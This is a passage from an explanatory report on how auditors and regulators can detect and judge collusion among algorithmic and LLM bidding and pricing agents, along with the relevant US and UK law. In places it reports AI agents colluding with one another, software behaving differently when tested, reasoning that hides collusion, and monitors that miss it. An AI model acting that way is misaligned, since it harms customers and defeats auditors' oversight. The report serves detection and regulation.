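| Also combine identities with very similar bids | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

The market appeared to have the equivalent of 15 equal competitors, but the number fell below five once the researchers counted identities with the same operator as one. An auditor can use this result without deciding why two bidders behave alike.

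The evidence for the detector is thin. The 24 pairs known to share an operator came from only six operators, and all the labels were for a single day. The researchers could label a builder's operator only if the builder had won a block. As an overall measure of accuracy, they estimated a 95% chance that a pair with a shared operator would have a higher correlation than a pair without one, but with so few operators, the plausible range runs from 75% to 99%.

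Similar bids are also a poor substitute for operator records. Grouping identities by their bids alone raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. One setting split an operator's five identities and merged two operators labeled as separate.

The block builders did not use language models either. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a shared model in one setting and the similarity of ordinary bidders in another, and they acknowledge that only an argument connects the two. A market of LLM agents might need a higher or lower threshold.

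Counting operators doesn't show whether bidders coordinate. An agency would count as one decision-maker even if it kept its five clients' bidding strictly separate, and two conspiring agents might count as two because they have different operators.

### Testing for regret

Agents can bid alike and still compete, so the auditor also needs to know whether each agent did what a competitor would have done. The auditor can test this by measuring the agent's regret, which is the extra profit it could have made by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that regulators require pricing algorithms to pass a regret test, using data the algorithms record while in use.

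Suppose an agent sets prices for a hotel where each room costs $40 to provide. Half the nights are busy and half are quiet. The agent charges $120 on busy nights and $80 on quiet ones.

| Price | Rooms sold, busy night | Profit, busy night | Rooms sold, quiet night | Profit, quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 100 | $4,000 | 60 | $2,400 |
| $100 | 90 | $5,400 | 30 | $1,800 |
| $120 | 60 | $4,800 | 10 | $800 |

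The simplest test compares what the agent makes with what it would have made by charging the best single price every night. The agent makes an average of $3,600 a night, and charging $100 every night would have made the same, so it has no regret by this measure.

Hartline, Long and Zhang use a stricter measure called calibrated regret, or swap regret. For each price the agent charged, it compares the agent's earnings on those nights with what another price would have earned. On the nights when the agent charged $120, a price of $100 would have earned $600 more a night. The regret averages $300 over all nights, so the agent fails the test.

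The test doesn't penalise the hotel for charging more on busy nights, even if its rivals do the same, because the hotels may all know when demand is high. A seller that responds well to the market it faces can also pass however its rivals behave, even if they are colluding.

The stricter measure matters because the simpler one can miss prices that are too high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that a rival can lead many common learning algorithms to charge more than the competitive price a substantial share of the time. Both sellers profit and still pass the simpler test.

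For each round, the auditor needs the price charged, the quantity sold and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose between prices. The 2024 version of the test also required the algorithm to try every possible price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement and accounts for untried prices by using the highest regret consistent with the data. If the probabilities are not available, the auditor can estimate them from the prices charged over a short period, provided the algorithm changes slowly.

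### What passing or failing means

An auditor usually doesn't know a seller's exact costs, so the test allows any cost within a plausible range. If the hotel's rooms cost $60 to provide instead of $40, its prices would have no regret at all. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can pass by appearing to have higher costs than it does. The auditor can address this by narrowing the range. If the hotel's accounts show that a room costs no more than $50, its regret is at least $150 a night, and the hotel fails the test again.

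A seller can fail the test without colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test flags algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn collusive strategies. The GPT agents that priced themselves out of the market in Lee's experiment would probably fail the test, although they made less profit than they would have by competing.

The test can also clear an operator that coordinates its clients' bids. In the earlier second-price example, where a slot was worth 10 cents to A and 8 to B, the operator withheld B's bid and A paid the outside bid of 5 cents. The seller lost 3 cents, but neither client has any regret, because A could not have done better and B would have had to pay 10 cents to beat A.

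In a first-price auction, B would have regret, because it could have outbid A's lowered bid at a profit. An auditor could detect this only with the operator's log of eligible clients and their values.

Budgets can cause false alarms here, as in the test for missing close bids, so a regret test would need to account for them.

Xu and colleagues prove that tests of only one agent's prices can miss harmful joint conduct, no matter how much data they use. Their simulations suggest that regret tests can miss it too.

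### Why useful information is not proof of collusion

Some proposed laws would prohibit pricing algorithms from exchanging information, even indirectly. Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that agents that learn well cannot always comply, because the learning itself reveals useful information.

Their proof uses a simple case. An agent chooses between three actions for 1,000 rounds, and conditions change halfway through.

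| Action | Payoff per round, first 500 rounds | Payoff per round, last 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than zero in total. But an agent with no calibrated regret must take action 1 in the first half and then action 2 for at least half of the second half, which earns it at least 250. It does better than any fixed action because its choices reflect the conditions around it. The full theorem replaces the change in conditions with a second learning agent, so each agent's behaviour carries information about the other.

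Hartline and colleagues designed these games to produce the result, and they accept that such games may not be typical of real markets. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much information competitive agents normally reveal, but it means an auditor cannot treat every informative pattern in their behaviour as a sign of collusion.

### Agents that avoid dominated strategies

Some learning agents will not keep prices high, at least in a simple market. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study agents that learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some other action. They prove that when two such agents with equal costs and equally good products compete on price, both end up close to the competitive price almost all the time.

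The proof eliminates prices one at a time. If a seller earns more by charging $9 than $10, whatever its rival charges, both agents will eventually stop charging $10. Then $8 may earn more than $9 against every remaining price, in which case they stop charging $9 too. This continues until only prices near the competitive level are left. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, with prices in whole cents, those are the prices within about 2 cents of $1.47.

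The result covers several standard learning algorithms, including every algorithm with low calibrated regret. Low regret compared with the best single price is not enough. Nisan and Zerah give an example in which agents that meet only this weaker standard reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers always buy from one of the two sellers.

The main exception to the theorem is agents that plan ahead. Such an agent may accept less profit today to avoid a price war tomorrow, whereas the agents the theorem covers learn to avoid actions that look worse in the short term. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method that gives weight to future rewards, or to the LLM agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which were instructed to maximise long-run profit.

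This makes the theorem more useful for designing agents than for detecting collusion. An operator could choose an algorithm of this kind to reduce the risk of tacit collusion, and an auditor could confirm the choice by inspecting the software. But the guarantee holds only if the other seller's agent also uses an algorithm of this kind and each agent chooses its own price, so it does not apply when one operator sets both prices jointly.

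### Testing how agents respond

When agents plan ahead, the auditor needs to know how they would respond if a rival competed harder. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that the auditor can query a fixed copy of each firm's pricing software. The auditor records the price each copy would set after every possible combination of past prices, then maps which prices lead to which.

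In simulations with Q-learning agents, some features of the map correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion. These included how many routes passed through the busiest point and how many arrows led into the prices where the agents settled. This work is a preliminary draft and has not shown that the same features identify collusion among LLM agents. An LLM agent that reads a long history of prices could face far too many possible situations to map.

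Tran and Yu's test needs no map, because it forces one agent to cut its price in a copy of the market. One pair of trained agents ignored price cuts, while another pair with almost the same prices and profits matched a cut and made it unprofitable.

The test requires a market that the auditor can copy. Where that is impossible, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica or comparing similar markets, though the results would be less precise. Their test also changes the price for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only longer price cuts. A shared operator has no need to punish its own agents, so a lack of response would not rule one out.

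### Inspecting instructions, data flows and logs

The operator's systems provide the most direct evidence of how it chose the bids. The auditor should start with the software that decides which client may bid. In Chen and colleagues' algorithms, an ordinary program makes this choice, so the operator could suppress bids even if every agent's instructions were innocent.

Reading the code works better for a short selection rule than for the model behind an agent. Hartline and colleagues note that code reviews are expensive, can expose trade secrets and reveal little about how a neural network will behave. Simulated tests cover only a small part of what an agent may encounter, and software can behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests.

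An auditor can test whether information passes between clients by making two copies of the operator's system, changing only client B's budget in one of them, and comparing client A's next bid in each. If the bids differ, A's bid depends in some way on B's budget. Differences in later bids are weaker evidence, because A's agent may be responding legitimately to B's visible bids.

The auditor should repeat this comparison many times, because a single difference between two bids could be random. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market through OpenAI's online service, only 23% to 45% of the responses matched, compared with 94% to 98% for models they ran on their own servers.

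Messages between agents may point to an agreement, but the auditor still has to check what the agents did next. In one of Tran and Yu's experiments, trading agents could send one message per period, and most of the messages were proposals to act together. No agent used a message to threaten a rival with punishment or to respond when another agent stopped cooperating.

Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that reading agents' reasoning is not enough on its own to detect collusion.

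Another approach is to look for signs of collusion in the models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect these signs in each agent, then combined the scores for the whole group. They tested four open-weight models, and no single way of combining the scores worked best on every task. The classifiers were trained on agents told to collude, and they only partly detected collusion that arose without such instructions.

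This method needs access to the model's internal activity, which an operator that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have. It could also miss coordination by a separate program, because the agents' internal activity might contain no sign of it.

### Records an operator should keep

An operator can make most of this work easier by keeping the right records from the start.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
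|---|---|
| The client, operator and model version behind each agent, with dates | Whether one party could choose both bids, and whether bidding changed after a model update |
| The selection rule, including earlier versions, and each client's consent to it | How the operator decided who could bid, and whether clients knew |
| Each client's goal, budget and return target, with every change | Whether low bids have an innocent explanation |
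| The eligible clients in each auction, their estimated values, and all bids considered or sent | Whether the operator held back a bid that would have affected the price |
| The price paid and each client's estimated result under independent bidding | Whether coordination left a client worse off |
| Information barriers, with a log of which people and agents opened each client's data | Whether A's bids could have depended on B's data |
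| Instructions, model settings and messages to other agents | Whether anyone told the agents to avoid competition |
| Fees and invoices | Whether the operator passed on its savings |

In the first example, where the agency held back shop B's bid, the log should record that both clients were eligible, that the operator bid only for A, and that A paid 2 cents instead of 6. An auditor could then see who saved money and who lost it.

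Information barriers need technical controls as well as a written policy. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent keep a separate working memory for each outside party it deals with. An operator can apply the same principle to its clients by giving each client's agent separate files and login details. If the operator pools the clients' data to coordinate their bids, it should record which data it used and which clients agreed.

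Operators may have little reason to keep these records voluntarily. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents take part and harms customers and the market. They therefore recommend that the rules of a shared marketplace make monitoring compulsory for everyone.

They also recommend that each participant sign its records with a cryptographic key, and that the shared log reveal any later changes. A signature shows who vouched for a record, but the record may have been false from the start. The auditor should therefore compare the operator's log with the marketplace's own record of bids and prices.

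## Deciding whether the coordination is unlawful

Even if an operator's log proves that the operator held back shop B's bid to save shop A money, that does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law. The main US and UK rules against collusion apply to agreements between independent parties, and experts disagree about whether two shops that hire the same agency have agreed on anything.

### The case that agency bidding is lawful

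Decarolis and colleagues detected coordination on 55% of the keywords they studied, but they consider it proper under US and EU antitrust law. They reason that an agency is a separate company from its advertisers, acts unilaterally to maximise its own profit, and is free to arrange its customers' bids. On this view, an agency that withdraws one client's bid is making its own decision, unlike two rival shops that agree not to bid against each other.

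This argument is most convincing when neither shop knows about the other. Each signs an ordinary contract for bidding services, and B may never learn that A is also a client. The seller can lose as much as it would to a bidding ring, but the size of the loss does not create an agreement between the shops. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp points out that the requirement of an agreement has long made it hard to act against small groups of sellers that reach cartel-like prices without communicating.

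Decarolis and colleagues make the argument in a footnote and cite no cases. It also fits poorly with their economic theory, in which the agency maximises its clients' combined profit rather than its own. Such an agency looks more like the clients' shared representative than an independent business.

They allow two possible exceptions. One is a "hub and spoke" cartel, in which advertisers hire a common agency with the explicit intent of coordinating their bids. The other is joint purchasing, in which several buyers combine their orders through one body, as hospitals often do to get better prices. Joint purchasing has its own rules and can be lawful. But a supplier normally knows when it is selling to a purchasing group, whereas an agency's clients may appear in an auction as unconnected bidders.

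### The case that clients agree through their operator

In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a third party (the hub) and need not communicate with each other. Hovenkamp argues that the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it. Competitors can therefore form a cartel by each agreeing with the same hub.

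If sellers send their data to a software company and get market statistics back, Hovenkamp considers this an exchange of information, which is often lawful. If each seller also commits to charging the price the software recommends, he regards the arrangement as price fixing, even though the sellers have promised each other nothing.

US courts have treated similar software differently. In 2023, a federal court in Tennessee, considering claims about RealPage's rent-recommendation software, described landlords as agreeing to set rents from a pool of their rivals' private data, while reasonably believing that the rivals did the same. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement where hotels used similar pricing software. The hotels were free to reject its recommendations, although they usually followed them and could have the software apply them automatically.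 Hovenkamp thinks the appeals court was wrong.

A bidding operator has more control than either software company because it places the bids itself. Hovenkamp counts cases where the provider controls pricing among the easy ones. But someone must still have agreed to the coordination. If B hired an agency only to spend its budget well, and did not know that the agency would weigh B's bids against A's, it is hard to say that B knowingly delegated a joint decision. An auditor therefore needs to find out what each client knew, as well as what the software did.

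### UK guidance and the hotel investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that hub-and-spoke collusion can include delegating pricing decisions to a hub or receiving recommendations based on combined data from several competitors. Under UK law, exchanging sensitive information through a third party can be illegal even if the competitors never explicitly agree to coordinate.

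The CMA tells businesses not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see that information. A business that uses the same algorithm as a competitor may break the law if it could reasonably expect the algorithm's recommendations to draw on the competitor's confidential data. The algorithm's provider can be liable too, for example if it advises rivals using confidential information from each. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover, and it now offers leniency to those who report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. A worried client therefore has a reason to report the operator before another client does.

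The guidance is about prices, and the main harm it describes is consumers paying more, whereas coordinated bidders push prices down. But the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements that fix purchase prices as well as selling prices, so it may still apply to an advertising agency's bids even though the guidance does not discuss them.

A current CMA investigation may clarify the rules on shared data. The CMA opened the case on 24 February 2026, just over a week before it published the guidance. According to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), it is examining whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar. The CMA planned to gather information until August 2026, and as of June it had not decided whether it had enough evidence to accuse anyone. Bisnow's *UK Watchdog Investigating Hoteliers,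 CoStar Over Data Sharing* notes that a US class action brought against CoStar and several hotel chains in 2024 was dismissed.

### The RealPage settlement

The US government sued RealPage in 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the government's two separate theories of unlawful agreement. One was that landlords agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage and use it. The other was that each landlord joined in aligning rents by agreeing to use software designed to align them. The second theory is closer to the situation of an agency's clients, who each sign their own contract with the same operator.

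RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The main terms appear in the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

- **Data used to set a rent.** With narrow exceptions, the software may use only public data and the property owner's own private data.
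- **Data used to train the models.** Competitors' private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases.
- **Control by the landlord.** RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation. If the software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set its own limits.
- **Supervision.** A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

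Hybrid Coordinated Pacing could not operate under the first of these terms because it must compare clients' private values and budgets. An operator under similar restrictions therefore could not offer its clients the algorithm's protection.

The settlement does not bind advertising agencies, however, and no court tried the government's claims. The Justice Department also says that suitable limits on data depend on the industry. It justifies the limit on the data's age partly by the length of leases, most commonly 12 months. An advertising budget may last a week, so a 12-month limit would have no comparable basis in advertising.

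According to Hovenkamp, a later settlement, reached in July 2026 between the Justice Department and Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage's software, also restricts direct exchanges of sensitive pricing information between landlords. Separating clients' data inside an operator's software would not help the clients if their employees discussed bidding with each other.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

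California amended its main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, through AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. A person may not use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations.

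A shared pricing algorithm is lawful under AB 325 if there is neither a conspiracy nor coercion, so Insurance Journal (2026) is too broad in describing the law as a ban on such algorithms. Legislators dropped an earlier version's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data (Morgan Lewis, 2025). The final definition is broader because it also covers algorithms that use public competitor data, but the law leaves most uses of these algorithms legal.

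The coercion rule probably would not change the result in a case like *Gibson*, because the hotels were free to reject the software's prices, though Hovenkamp believes it would. The law does not define coercion, so a court might have to decide whether an operator coerces its clients by refusing to serve anyone who wants to approve bids.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Under federal law, a plaintiff must generally allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. In California, a plaintiff now only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, as Paul Weiss explains. This matters because bid data alone can rarely rule out innocent explanations. A plaintiff whose case survives the early stage can demand the operator's logs, but must still prove an agreement to win.

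In June 2026, drivers filed one of the first lawsuits under the new law, accusing Marathon, Circle K and other petrol station operators of colluding through Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system (Rico, 2026). They allege that this raised petrol prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, they claim that the stations delegated pricing to a common algorithm with access to confidential information. A ruling on that claim could help clarify when delegating pricing amounts to an agreement.

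### Which rules reach buyers' bids

Most of the recent cases about algorithms concern sellers' prices, but several of the laws also cover buyers. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* notes that the Sherman Act and the Cartwright Act prohibit bid rigging. AB 325 defines price to include money "given in payment" for a product or service, which could cover an advertiser's payment for an ad slot.

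| Rule | Whose conduct it covers | What an authority or plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act and Cartwright Act | Sellers and buyers | An agreement that restrains trade |
| UK Competition Act | Sellers and buyers | An agreement or coordinated practice between businesses, which may run through a third party |
| RealPage settlement | RealPage, for rents | A breach of the settlement's terms |
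| AB 325 | Sellers, and probably buyers | A common algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion |
| US spectrum-auction rules | Bidders | A breach of the auction's own rules, such as one person bidding for two applicants |

AB 325 can still be difficult to apply to agencies, because it counts an algorithm as common only if two or more people use it. If only the agency operates the software, a court would have to decide whether its clients also count as users.

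### A market that bars common bidders

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sells licences to use radio spectrum in the US, regulates common bidders directly. CustomsMobile reproduces its rule as of August 2026: "No person may serve as an authorized bidder for more than one auction applicant." To enforce it, the FCC does not have to show that the bidder coordinated anything or that the government lost money.

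The FCC (2025) applied this rule to Auction 113, a sale of 200 licences. Each applicant had to name one to three people who could bid for it. Nobody could control two applicants, and applicants could not discuss their bids or strategies with each other from the application deadline until winners' down payments were due. The FCC also withheld bidders' identities during the auction, which made retaliation and collusion harder.

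Some companies, but not national mobile carriers, may still bid together by forming a consortium or joint venture that applies as a single bidder. Everyone can then see how many independent bidders there are, and the members cannot fake competition by submitting separate bids.

The FCC wrote the rule for human bidders, and it could have a gap where AI agents are concerned. Two applicants might each name a different employee of the same operator, while one program chose the bids for both. The ban on sharing strategies would probably constrain them more than the ban on common bidders. A party with a disclosed ownership interest in more than one applicant must also prevent anyone acting for it from knowing the bidding plans of more than one of them. The FCC does not accept such controls as a defence if there is specific evidence that information passed between applicants.

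An advertising exchange would lose more than a spectrum auction does by adopting these rules. A spectrum auction has a fixed list of applicants who prepare for months, whereas many advertisers need an agency to take part at all. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that agencies can bring in more advertisers and improve ad quality. An exchange might do better to require each agency to disclose which clients it represents.

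### One operator that pools rivals' budgets with their knowledge

Suppose shops A and B each sign a contract saying the operator will use both shops' budgets and values to decide which of them bids. Each shop knows that a direct rival has delegated the same decision, and each gives the operator information that it would not give the rival. This arrangement comes close to the explicit intent that Decarolis and colleagues treat as an exception, and to the CMA's description of competitors delegating decisions to a hub.

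The most important facts are what each shop knew when it signed and whether it joined because the other shop had. An investigator would also want to know whether the operator advertised the service as a way to stop rivals from bidding against each other, and whether each shop could still set its own limits or reject the operator's choices.

An operator that treats its clients fairly will explain how it chooses between them and keep a record of their consent, but that record could help prove that the clients conspired. If the operator tells its clients nothing, they have a better defence against a charge of collusion, but they cannot judge whether the operator is serving them well.

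It is unclear whether the shops could defend the arrangement as joint purchasing. This defense would be stronger if the seller knew they were buying as a group and could refuse to deal with them on those terms. None of the algorithm cases above involves an agency bidding for competing advertisers, so the shops could not rely on a ruling about their own situation.

### One operator that keeps client data apart

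The operator could instead give each shop its own agent, files and budget, and keep each agent from using the other shop's data. If the separation is real, this is the safest of the three arrangements, because the operator decides independently for each client. The fact that both shops hired it is then weak evidence of collusion.

The auditor should look for a program that sees both clients' bids, such as one that runs a platform's internal auction. Even if the two agents are completely separate, that program compares A's bid with B's and withholds one of them. The operator's legal argument would then depend on whether it acted unilaterally rather than on whether it kept the clients' data apart.

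Shared training data are harder to judge. An operator might train one model on both shops' past campaigns and give each shop a separate copy. The RealPage settlement allows some training on competitors' old data, but the CMA advises businesses not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices at all, and it sets no age after which the data become safe to use. It is unclear how either approach would apply to a model that has learned general bidding patterns from thousands of campaigns.

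### Separate operators that use a shared model

Finally, suppose A and B have different operators whose agents run on the same AI model. Sharing a supplier is not an agreement, so an investigator would need to know whether the supplier passes information between the operators, either directly or by training the model on their confidential data. It would also matter whether the operators discussed their choice of model, or chose it because they expected it to avoid competition.

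AB 325 could apply even if all the data are public. If both operators feed records of competitors' prices to the model, the model may meet the definition of a common pricing algorithm. A plaintiff would still need to show conspiracy or coercion, and similar bids would be poor evidence of either.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, however, restricts a shared method even without shared secrets. RealPage sometimes uses an artificial demand curve that contains no private data and no record of actual leases. The settlement bars it from using the same curve for competing owners' properties in the same local area, because a shared curve could align their rents. But the Department negotiated that restriction with a company it had accused of collusion, and did not present it as a general rule for AI suppliers.

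The hardest case is when agents learn to avoid competition without anyone intending it. Hovenkamp argues that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. In the UK, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion* suggests that businesses may be responsible for their agents' actions under competition law, as they already are under consumer law. But responsibility for an agent does not settle whether two agents that adapted to each other's bids made an agreement. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that the businesses reached any understanding.
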